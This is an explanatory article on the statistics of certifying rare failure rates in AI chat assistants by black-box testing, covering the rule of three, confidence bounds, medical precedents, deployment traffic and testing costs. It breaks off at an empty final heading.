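# How many tests it takes to certify a rare failure rate in a widely used AI system

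## What does it mean to certify a failure rate by testing?

Certifying a failure rate by testing means running a system many times, counting how often it fails, and concluding from the count that its probability of failing is below a stated limit. Manufacturers do this for vehicle parts. Medicine adopted a related practice after some harmful mistakes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recounts that early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and that thalidomide was among the failures that followed.

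Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, face the same problem. These models compose their answers partly at random, so the same request can get a good response one time and a bad one the next. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, attributes the difficulty to scale, because an evaluation may cover thousands of examples while a model in use may process billions of queries a day.

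Suppose a developer expects its chat assistant to handle N = 300 million interactions, each consisting of one user request and the assistant's response. Suppose also that one kind of failure is serious every time it happens, such as saying that a dangerous dose of a common medicine is safe. If each interaction has probability p of producing this failure, the developer should expect about N × p such failures.

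An average score is a poor guide to that number. Developers usually report results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, as the percentage the system got right. Scores of 99.9% and 99.999% look alike in a table and may round to the same figure, but in the example they correspond to 300,000 and 3,000 serious failures. An ordinary benchmark would not reliably separate the two systems either, because on 1,000 questions the worse one has a 37% chance of a perfect score and the better one has a 99% chance.

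Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found such hidden differences between real models. They generated about 100,000 variations of a grade-school arithmetic problem and counted a failure when the majority answer over 16 attempts was wrong. Two small models both scored above 99.9%, but one had an estimated failure rate of 0.0254% and the other 0.0614%. Over 300 million interactions, those rates would mean about 76,000 and 184,000 failures. An average also gives an arithmetic slip the same weight as a dangerous medical answer, so a certifier has to name one kind of failure and count only that.

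### The model of independent trials

Certification calculations use a simple model. The system keeps the same internal parameters, instructions and settings in every trial. For each trial, the tester draws a request at random from a fixed distribution, in which every request has a set probability of being chosen, then submits it and records the response. A grader (a person, a program or another AI model) marks the response as a failure or a success. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones. The failure rate p is the unknown probability that a trial ends in failure.

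Both the choice of request and the system's response are random. Kim and colleagues therefore define the failure rate as the probability that a given input produces a failure, averaged over the input distribution. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may mean that every request carries a small risk, or that one request in 1,000 always fails and the rest are safe. As long as each trial starts with a freshly drawn request, the failure count has the same distribution in both cases, so the tester does not need to know which one holds.

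Under these assumptions the number of failures k in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same set-up for control policies that a machine has learned by trial and error. Each trial is a whole episode of the policy's operation. The method draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for each episode, because the binomial formula fails if episodes influence one another. For the chat assistant, a trial is one request and its response.

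Kaur objects to treating p as a property of the model alone, and the objection seems right, because the observed rate also depends on how testers elicit failures, the scoring rule, the kind of threat considered and the sampling protocol. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers, for example, will raise p even if the model stays the same. If a certificate omits these details, readers can't tell what rate it limits.

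A certified failure rate must also specify which population of questions it covers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, and this assumption lets a tester infer something beyond the test itself. In its *New Report* of February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader population of similar questions. Certification concerns the broader population, since the developer of the chat assistant cares about 300 million requests that users have yet to write. The binomial formula cannot show whether the test population resembles those requests.

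### Certifying, estimating and comparing

Testers can use the same kind of trial to show that p is below a target, to estimate p, or to show that one system fails less often than another, but these tasks require very different numbers of trials. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) works out all three for self-driving cars, using American drivers' 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. The right-hand column below applies the same formulas to the chat assistant, with a benchmark rate of 1 in 100,000.

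| Task, at 95% confidence | Miles of driving (Kalra and Paddock) | Trials of the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that the rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million | about 300,000 |
| Estimate a rate near the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion | about 9.6 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% better than the benchmark, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement | 11 billion | about 12.4 million |

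Certification takes the fewest trials because it can succeed with no observed failures. The tester runs just enough trials that a system with the target failure rate would very probably have failed at least once. Kalra and Paddock stress that this number is a lower bound, since a real system may well fail during the test.

Estimating a failure rate requires observing failures. After x failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 9.6 million trials. Kim and colleagues similarly calculate that estimating this rate with a standard error one tenth its size takes about 10 million runs.

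Comparing two failure rates takes steeply more trials as the gap between them narrows. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing an improvement of 5% instead of 20% would require 215 billion miles. They also assume the human death rate is known exactly. With two AI models, both rates would be unknown, and by the same approximation each model would need more than twice the trials in the table. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions, which reduces the noise in the difference when the models tend to fail the same questions.

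Confusing certification of a failure rate with comparison of two models can make a test look better or worse than it is. Kaur considers a harm that occurs in 1% of trials. A run of 299 trials without a failure is enough to certify a limit of 1% with at most a 5% risk of error, but it takes about 3,679 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails half as often as the other. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to certify the limit but has only a 22.6% chance of detecting that difference. Treating a comparison as a certification is probably the more dangerous mistake in practice, because showing that a new assistant fails half as often as the old one doesn't show whether either meets the target.

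### What 95% confidence means

Suppose the certifier's target rate p0 is 1 in 10,000, and the certifier decides in advance to run 29,956 trials and certify the system only if none fails. That is the smallest number of trials, n, for which (1 − p0)^n, the chance that a system exactly at the target passes, is at most 5%. The rule of three, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, gives a round 30,000. If a thousand teams each independently ran this test on a system whose true rate was just above the target, each would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so around 50 would wrongly certify the system. If the true rate were twice the target, only two or three teams would.

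The rule therefore limits false certification, meaning the approval of a system whose true rate exceeds the target, to 5% of campaigns, however bad the system is. The 95% refers only to this limit.

The same reasoning covers campaigns in which some trials fail. The tester computes an upper confidence bound on p from n and k, using a rule that puts the bound below p in at most a fraction α of repeated campaigns, whatever the value of p. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The certifier approves the system when the bound is at or below p0. If p is above p0, the certifier can approve the system only when the bound is below p, which happens in at most a fraction α of campaigns.

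The 95% in a certification describes how often the testing procedure would give a correct ceiling over a long series of uses, so it does not follow that a particular certified system has a 95% probability of meeting the target. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who devised confidence intervals, insisted on this distinction, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the error to confusing what the tester knows before seeing the data with what the tester knows afterwards. Beforehand, the procedure has a known chance of producing a ceiling below the true rate. Afterwards, there is one ceiling and one true rate, and the ceiling is either high enough or it isn't. The mistake is common even among people who write about statistics. A 2026 systematic review,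 *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, includes a case in which researchers presented a version of it as the correct interpretation.

Suppose 1,000 different systems go through the 29,956-trial campaign, and 900 of them fail at just over 1 in 10,000 while the other 100 fail at 1 in a million. About 45 of the bad systems and about 97 of the good ones will pass. Only 68% of the 142 certified systems then meet the target, although every certificate carries 95% confidence. If 900 of the systems were good and 100 were bad, more than 99% of the certified systems would meet it. The test is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the mix of systems tested. A certifier who wants a probability for one particular system must therefore supply a prior probability, a judgment of how likely each failure rate was before the test.

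The guarantee limits how often testing approves bad systems, but not how often it rejects good ones. Under the same rule, a system that fails at half the target rate would pass fewer than one campaign in four. The guarantee also depends on the model of independent trials being true, since Neyman's 95% holds "in valid applications", as Greenland and colleagues put it.

The 95% confidence level is a convention, not a mathematical requirement. Kalra and Paddock report that 95% and 99% are both widely used, while the automotive industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. For a failure that is serious every time it occurs, 95% seems more like a minimum than a cautious choice.

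### Why a certifier may have only black-box testing

Outside evaluators often can't inspect a system to work out when it will fail, which makes counting failures more important. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send queries and examine the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives evaluators full access, so they can examine the internal activity during a response and retrain the model. The paper reports that outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access.

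Companies limit access because deeper access takes staff time to set up securely and raises the risk of leaks. Even an evaluator who sees only next-word probabilities may be able to reconstruct parts of a model's design, and one who can retrain the model may learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal protections, many already routine in other industries, could probably manage these risks. For now, developers decide what outsiders may see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

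Full access would not remove the need for tests either. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its focus from a long-term effort to fully understand models' internal mechanisms to safety work that is useful sooner. Part of that work is monitoring internal activity for problems that a model's outputs and written reasoning might not reveal. Such monitoring may catch individual failures that a black-box tester would miss, but it does not put an upper limit on how often the chat assistant will fail in 300 million interactions.

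The strength of black-box testing is that the resulting bound is as valid for a system nobody understands as for a simple one, because the binomial formula does not depend on how the system works. *CORE-RL* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method whose guarantee holds for every number of trials and every possible failure rate. But all of the assurance has to come from the number of trials, which outsiders do not always control. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. For evaluators who have to wait for the public version, limits on the rate of queries may keep samples too small for a statistically significant result.

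## What does a test with no failures prove?

A test with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit depends only on the number of trials and the confidence the tester wants, and it is never zero. People sometimes treat it as zero, however. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a proponent called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because the site had no reported incidents.

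### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a tester runs the chat assistant through n = 3,000 independent trials and the grader finds no failure. If the failure rate is p, each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, and because the trials are independent the chance that all of them succeed is

(1 − p)^n

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures is 74%, so the tester should expect a clean record. The chance falls to 5% at 1 in 1,000 and to about a quarter of 1% at 1 in 500. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence against higher failure rates than against lower ones.

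The upper confidence bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to α, the risk of error that the tester accepts. Setting (1 − p)^n = α and taking the nth root of both sides gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), 3,000 trials with no failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is higher than that, fewer than 5% of 3,000-trial tests will have no failures, as 95% confidence requires.

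Taking logarithms instead gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln α. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ ln(1/α) / n

With α = 0.05, the numerator is ln 20 ≈ 2.996, which rounds up to 3 and gives the rule of three. Both approximations raise the ceiling, so the rule is always conservative.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three | Excess over the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 5.2% |
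| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.64% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.19% |

The error in the 3/n approximation matters only for very small tests. In one of the letters in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne puts the error at 7.8% for 20 trials and proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more trials. Browne also misstates the exact formula, writing 0.95 where 0.05 should be. A tester who used that formula would report an upper bound almost 60 times too low.

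In the other letter, Eddings interprets the exact bound without imagining repeated test campaigns. A perfect system would be certain to produce no failures. The 95% bound is therefore the highest failure rate at which a record with no failures is at least one twentieth as probable as it would be for a perfect system.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, applies the exact formula to a very small sample. In a control arm, none of 20 components triggered a false signal. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate, which passes because the tolerance, fixed beforehand, was 20%. It also states that this result does not mean the evaluator has no false positives. Zero failures is the best possible result, so 20 trials could not have met a tolerance below 13.9%.

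### How many trials a target rate requires

Planning a test means running the formula the other way. For a target rate p0, the certifier needs the smallest whole number n that satisfies

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0)

The table gives exact results for the first five target rates and results to four significant figures for the rest. Every entry assumes that no trial fails.

| Target rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
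|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 690,773 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |
| 1 in 10 million | 29.96 million | 46.05 million | 69.08 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 299.6 million | 460.5 million | 690.8 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.996 billion | 4.605 billion | 6.908 billion |

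Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% cuts the risk of error by a factor of 50 but takes only 2.3 times as many trials. This is because each additional trial multiplies a bad system's chance of passing by 1 − p0. Doubling the length of a test squares that chance, so a 5% risk becomes 0.25%.

Lowering the target rate p0 by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many trials at any confidence level. Even at 50% confidence, a target of 1 in 100,000 requires about 69,000 trials with no failures.

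Once the number of trials is fixed, the certifier can still trade a lower ceiling on the failure rate for higher confidence, or the reverse. A run of 29,956 trials with no failures supports a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or about 1 in 4,300 at 99.9%. The extra confidence protects only against luck in which trials were drawn, so it doesn't help if the grader misses failures.

If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174, according to Kaur. A model that produced harmful output in one trial in 1,000 would still have a 59.4% chance of producing none in the test. Kaur wants laboratories to publish the bound instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs. This seems a modest request, since the calculation needs only the number of trials.

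### One-sided and two-sided bounds

The bound derived above is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk of setting the upper limit too low. A two-sided 95% interval also has a lower limit, and the usual construction allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. Putting α = 0.025 into the approximation gives ln 40 ≈ 3.69, so the upper limit after a test with no failures rises from 3/n to about 3.7/n.

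When a test has no failures, the lower limit of the confidence interval is zero. A failure rate cannot be below zero, so the 2.5% allowance for a lower limit that is too high is unused. Breitung and Maes criticize the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for this reason, since with no failures it is wider than its stated confidence level requires. A certifier can avoid the problem by using a one-sided upper bound, because certification never uses the lower limit.

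Certifying a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no failures using a one-sided bound, and 3,688, or 23% more, using a two-sided interval.

A tester can get a two-sided interval without noticing, because some software returns one by default. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) includes code that computes intervals with SciPy, a standard Python library, using a function with this default. After 3,000 trials with no failures, it gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.123%, rather than the one-sided limit of 0.0998%. The mistake is harmless for a certifier because it only makes the system look a little worse.

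The opposite mistake understates the risk. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a recent study of a device for cancer and intensive-care patients, reports 3/n as the upper bound of a two-sided 95% interval. With the usual equal split of the error probability between the two tails, 3/n is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval.

Testers should also choose one kind of bound before they see the results. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object to methods that analysts use only when they observe no events, because switching methods according to the data can make the inferences incoherent. Suppose a tester reports an upper bound of 3/n after a campaign with no failures, but a two-sided 95% interval after a campaign with any failures. When the true rate is just above 3/n, about 5% of campaigns have no failures, so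 the reported upper bound is too low. About another 1% have so many failures that the interval's lower bound is too high. The combined procedure is therefore wrong about 6% of the time, although each method is labeled 95%.

### Why the usual error bar disappears

Most error bars on AI benchmarks come from a different formula, which relies on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent results follows a roughly bell-shaped, or normal, distribution. If a fraction p̂ of n trials failed, the 95% interval is

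p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

When no trial fails, p̂ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. Taken at face value, this would mean that the system is certain never to fail, whether there were ten trials or ten million. This happens because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation among the observed results, and when no trial fails, the results don't vary.

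Bowyer and colleagues computed confidence intervals for models on a real 20-question benchmark of tool use, and found that some collapsed to a point while others extended past 0% or 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) gave emergency medicine the same warning decades earlier. It notes that the common approximate methods cannot handle a study with no adverse events, and that researchers often give no interval in such cases.

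Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an improved approximation, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice. That advice suits someone reporting a benchmark score, but it is risky for a certifier. Their main simulations spread the true accuracy evenly between 0% and 100%, so systems that almost never fail have little influence on the results. After a test with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is about 2.7/n. A system whose failure rate is just above that bound has a 6.7% chance of passing the test without a failure, so a certifier who used it would exceed the 5% limit on the risk of false certification. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound with no failures is exactly the bound derived above, and it keeps the risk within that limit.

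### How medicine came to use the rule

In 1934, the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published a method for bounding a failure rate after any number of observed failures. The rule of three covers only the case of no failures. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) say in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that the rule's origin is unknown and that it was first discussed in medical literature in 1975.

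"If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, made the rule well known. Its examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. In 1997 Jovanovic and Levy showed that a Bayesian analysis that initially treats every failure rate as equally likely gives almost the same result, 3/(n + 1).

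*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the standard agent.

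The report is therefore very weak evidence about which agent is safer. If the new one were exactly as risky as the old, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react. Even if it were ten times as risky, the chance would be 8%. To certify at 95% confidence that the new agent is no riskier than the old, doctors would need 1,996 patients in a row without a reaction.

Surgeons had been drawing stronger conclusions from similar records. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix or gallbladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The 95% ceilings on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, which by the rule correspond to series of about 750 and 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues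 call it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

Hammad and colleagues report that drug companies use the rule, under regulatory requirements, to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. They also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group, using the subgroup's size as n. Likewise, if only 300 of the chat assistant's 3,000 clean trials were in Spanish, the upper limit on the failure rate for Spanish requests is 1%, ten times the overall limit.

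Hammad and colleagues give an example of how little a large trial with no cases can show about a rare harm. A company follows 6,000 patients for six months, or 3,000 person-years in total, and sees no liver failure. The upper limit on the rate is then 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure occurs without the drug at 1 case per 100,000 person-years, the trial cannot rule out a hundredfold increase.

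A longer trial would not really solve this. Lowering the ceiling to the background rate would take about 300,000 person-years without a case, but the background rate alone would produce three cases on average in that time. Even a harmless drug would therefore have only a 5% chance of passing. A test with no failures can certify a rate only when the system's true rate is well below it.

### A ceiling is not an estimate

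The ceiling is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the test results, and the true rate may be far lower. An assistant that fails once in a million interactions has a 99.7% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 5,000 has a 55% chance. If neither fails during the test, both get a ceiling of 0.1%, although the second assistant's true failure rate is 200 times the first's.

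Clean records of different lengths can also mislead. An assistant with 30,000 clean trials has a ceiling ten times lower than one with 3,000, but only because it was tested more. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a small series of operations has a high ceiling even when the operations are no more dangerous.

When a test has no failures, the usual best estimate of the failure rate, failures divided by trials, is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites earlier criticism that this is inadequate for risk-averse decisions. Statisticians have proposed several substitutes. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n), where n is the number of trials, which comes from minimizing the largest expected error. Breitung and Maes prefer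 1/(n + 2), the Bayesian average when every rate is equally likely beforehand. A rule used in explosives testing uses the rate at which a test has an even chance of producing no failures, roughly 0.7/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, these rules estimate the failure rate at 0.013%, 0.033% and 0.023%. The test record is the same for all three, so the differences come from the rules' assumptions. Over 300 million interactions, the lowest estimate would mean about 40,000 failures and the highest about 100,000.

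Such estimates can also suggest an improvement that nobody has shown. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital that had two complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then added an X-ray check and had no known complications in the next 125. Their formula gives 0.32% for the new procedure, and they conclude that the risk has fallen. But if the check had made no difference, there would still have been a 61% chance of no complications in 125 insertions. The ceiling of 2.4% is too high to show whether the check helped, but it doesn't suggest that the risk fell.

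Treating the ceiling as an estimate causes trouble too. Guidance tells drug companies to use the rule of three to derive the frequency of a side effect first discovered after a drug is on the market. Hammad and colleagues note that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. A high figure is not always cautious either, because overstating a test's false-positive rate makes a serious illness look less likely. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at just under 2% with the ceiling of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate, and at about 5% with their own estimate of that rate, which drew on other medical knowledge.

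Adding ceilings together exaggerates the risk because each one already allows for bad luck, and Quigley and colleagues warn that this pessimism compounds. Suppose the developer of the chat assistant tests for ten kinds of dangerous answer and sees none of them in 3,000 trials. The ceiling for each kind is 0.1%, and the ten ceilings add up to 1%. But if the developer decides before testing to count any of the ten as a failure, the same 3,000 trials give a ceiling of 0.1% for all ten kinds combined.

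## How many tests does a very large deployment need, and how many are run?

A developer who wants to limit the number of failures in deployment has to choose how many failures are tolerable, convert that number into a target failure rate, and then calculate how many trials are needed to test for that rate.

### From tolerated failures to trials

Since a deployment of N interactions produces about N × p failures, a developer who will tolerate an expected number m needs a target rate of

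p0 = m / N

By the rule of three, certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes about 3/p0 trials without a failure, which is

n ≈ 3N / m

For the chat assistant, with N = 300 million, holding expected failures to one takes about 900 million clean trials.

An expected number of one still leaves room for bad luck. An assistant that fails once in 300 million interactions on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once during the deployment, and a 26% chance of failing more than once. A developer who regards even one failure as unacceptable may prefer to limit the chance of any failure at all, which is

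1 − (1 − p)^N

Call the highest acceptable chance δ. Setting the expression equal to δ and taking logarithms gives a target rate of about −ln(1 − δ)/N. When δ is small, −ln(1 − δ) is close to δ, so the target rate is about δ/N and the number of clean trials is

n ≈ 3N / δ

Holding the chance of any failure to 1% takes about 90 billion clean trials. The approximation overestimates the number needed for larger values of δ. At δ = 50%, it gives 1.8 billion trials, but 1.3 billion are enough.

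| Limit for a deployment of 300 million interactions | Target rate | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Size of test relative to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expected failures | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 expected failures | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1% |
| 30 expected failures | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10% |
| 1 expected failure | 1 in 300 million | 900 million | 3 times |
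| 10% chance of any failure | 1 in 2.8 billion | 8.5 billion | 28 times |
| 1% chance of any failure | 1 in 30 billion | 90 billion | 300 times |

Certifying at most one expected failure in a deployment of N interactions thus takes a test with no failures that is three times as large as the deployment. A system exactly at the target fails once per N interactions on average, so it has a 37% chance of getting through N trials without failing. That chance falls to 14% after 2N trials and 5% after 3N.

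If a developer tests a fraction f as many interactions as the deployment will have and sees no failures, the upper limit on expected failures in the deployment is 3/f. Testing with 1% of the deployment's volume therefore leaves up to 300 expected failures, whether the deployment has 300 million interactions or 300 billion. As a service grows, the developer must run proportionally more trials to keep the same limit.

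The assistant would also have to fail no more than about once in 17.5 billion interactions, 58 times less often than the target allows, to have a 95% chance of passing 900 million trials without a failure.

The figure of 90 billion is so large partly because it combines two demands, 95% confidence in the test and a 99% chance of a clean deployment. A developer could instead ask how often the whole procedure would go wrong, meaning that the system passes its test and then fails in deployment. For n trials, that probability is

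(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The chance that a system passes its test and then fails in deployment is small when the failure rate p is very low, because the deployment will probably be clean, and small when p is high, because the test will probably catch the problem. It peaks in between. If the test and the deployment are the same size, the peak is 25%, at the rate where each has an even chance of being clean. Lowering the peak to 5% takes a test about 6.9 times the size of the deployment, or 2.1 billion trials for the chat assistant, and lowering it to 1% takes about 11 billion. This is a reasonable standard for someone who cares only about avoiding a pass followed by a failure, but a system that has passed may still have more than a 1% chance of failing.

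A developer may want to limit injuries rather than failures. If a fraction h of failures leads to an injury, tolerating H expected injuries means tolerating m = H/h failures. Suppose one in 100 users who receive the dangerous answer takes the dose and is injured. One expected injury then corresponds to 100 failures, and the number of clean trials needed falls from 900 million to 9 million. This reduction depends on h, which testing the assistant cannot measure.

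Kaur instead compares the two mistakes a regulator could make. Suppose releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the regulator initially thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be p (unsafe) or p/2 (acceptable). Release makes sense only once the odds of the higher rate have fallen to 1 to 100. Each clean trial multiplies those odds by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), or roughly 1 − p/2, so the regulator needs about 9.2/p clean trials.

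For a p of 1 in 10,000, the exact requirement is 92,097 trials, compared with 29,956 for 95% confidence. For a p of 1 in 300 million, it is about 2.8 billion. The requirement is higher partly because the test must distinguish p from a rate only half as large, which would also produce many clean records. Real uncertainty is rarely confined to two rates, so the calculation is most useful for showing how the stakes affect the number of trials.

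### How much traffic a large service handles

A deployment of 300 million interactions is small compared with OpenAI's ChatGPT, the largest chat service. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent an average of 2,627 million messages a day in the week ending 26 June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At the 2025 rate, 300 million messages arrive in less than three hours. The daily figure is an exact count for the consumer plans and excludes the business, enterprise and education plans.

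OpenAI's more recent figures count users rather than messages. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. In July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If the average has not changed, 1.2 billion users would send about 31 billion messages a week, or 4.4 billion a day.

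That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, which would push the average up. But the finding comes from accounts created since October 2025, and new users keep joining, which pulls the average down.

The number of users is uncertain too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI's 2025 method could count one person several times, because it identified logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie. This double counting doesn't affect the 2025 message total, and it would distort the 2026 estimate only if OpenAI changed its counting method between the two dates. Radar Digital says it is unclear when OpenAI began including visitors without accounts in its published totals.

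At roughly 4.4 billion messages a day, a system handles about 1.6 trillion interactions a year. Certifying a limit of one expected failure a year would take about 4.8 trillion trials without a failure. Even a limit of one expected failure a day would take about 13 billion.

A developer can reduce the number of tests it needs by counting only the interactions in which the failure could happen. Chatterji and colleagues classified a sample of messages and estimated that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, or about 50 million messages a day at the June 2025 volume. If a certain kind of harmful advice could arise only in those messages, showing that it occurs at most once a day on average would take 150 million trials without a failure from that category, instead of 7.9 billion from all traffic.

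The test would still be three times as large as the traffic it covers. The developer would also have to be right that other messages carry no risk, which seems doubtful for many harms. For example, a request to edit an email could contain a question about a medicine dose.

### What the tests would cost

The cost of a trial depends on the model, the length of the task and the grading method. The calculation below assumes one cent for a short chat trial, which covers generating a response of a few hundred words and having a second model grade it. It assumes $10 for a long agent task, in which the model works for a few hours with software tools in an isolated computer environment and another model grades the record. Both are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the total costs scale in proportion to them.

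| Target rate | Clean trials | Short chat, at $0.01 | Long agent task, at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in 300 million | 900 million | $9 million | $9 billion |
| 1 in 30 billion | 90 billion | $900 million | $900 billion |

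For short chats, testing to a target of 1 in a million is cheap, and a large developer could afford even the $9 million test of 900 million chats. The computing capacity also exists, since ChatGPT handled about that many chats every eight hours in mid-2025. Certifying at most a 1% chance of any failure would take 90 billion trials, or about 34 days of that traffic. This would cost $900 million, which no developer is likely to spend on testing for one kind of failure.

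For agent tasks, the cost of testing becomes a serious obstacle at a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, and testing becomes unaffordable well before 1 in 300 million. Time is also a problem, because 900 million two-hour tasks would take about two years even with 100,000 copies of the agent running at once.

An agent service will probably handle fewer tasks than a chat service handles messages, so it needs fewer tests. For 3 million tasks, certifying that the expected number of failures is at most one takes 9 million trials without a failure. At the assumed price, those trials would cost $90 million, three times the roughly $30 million it would cost to run the deployment itself.

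If a trial costs as much as a real interaction, whatever the price, certifying at most m expected failures costs 3/m times as much as running the service. Testing costs 1% of the running cost if the developer tolerates 300 expected failures, and three times the running cost if it tolerates only one. For a developer that can spend a fixed share of its budget on testing, the number of failures it tolerates matters more than the price of a trial.

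Human grading would change the result for short chats. At one minute per response, 900 million trials would take 15 million hours to grade, or about 7,500 people working for a year. Even the 300,000 trials for a target of 1 in 100,000 would take two or three people a year. Testing for very low failure rates is therefore practical only with automated graders, whose errors would affect the measured rate.

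The price of agent tasks is becoming more relevant. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes a shift from "asking" to "doing", in which people give models complex work with many steps. Within OpenAI, its agent Codex produces 99.8% of weekly output tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text. Its share of interactions is surely much lower, because one agent task can produce as much text as many chats. But a certifier who counts each whole task as one trial has to pay for all of its tokens.

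### The sizes of widely used safety tests

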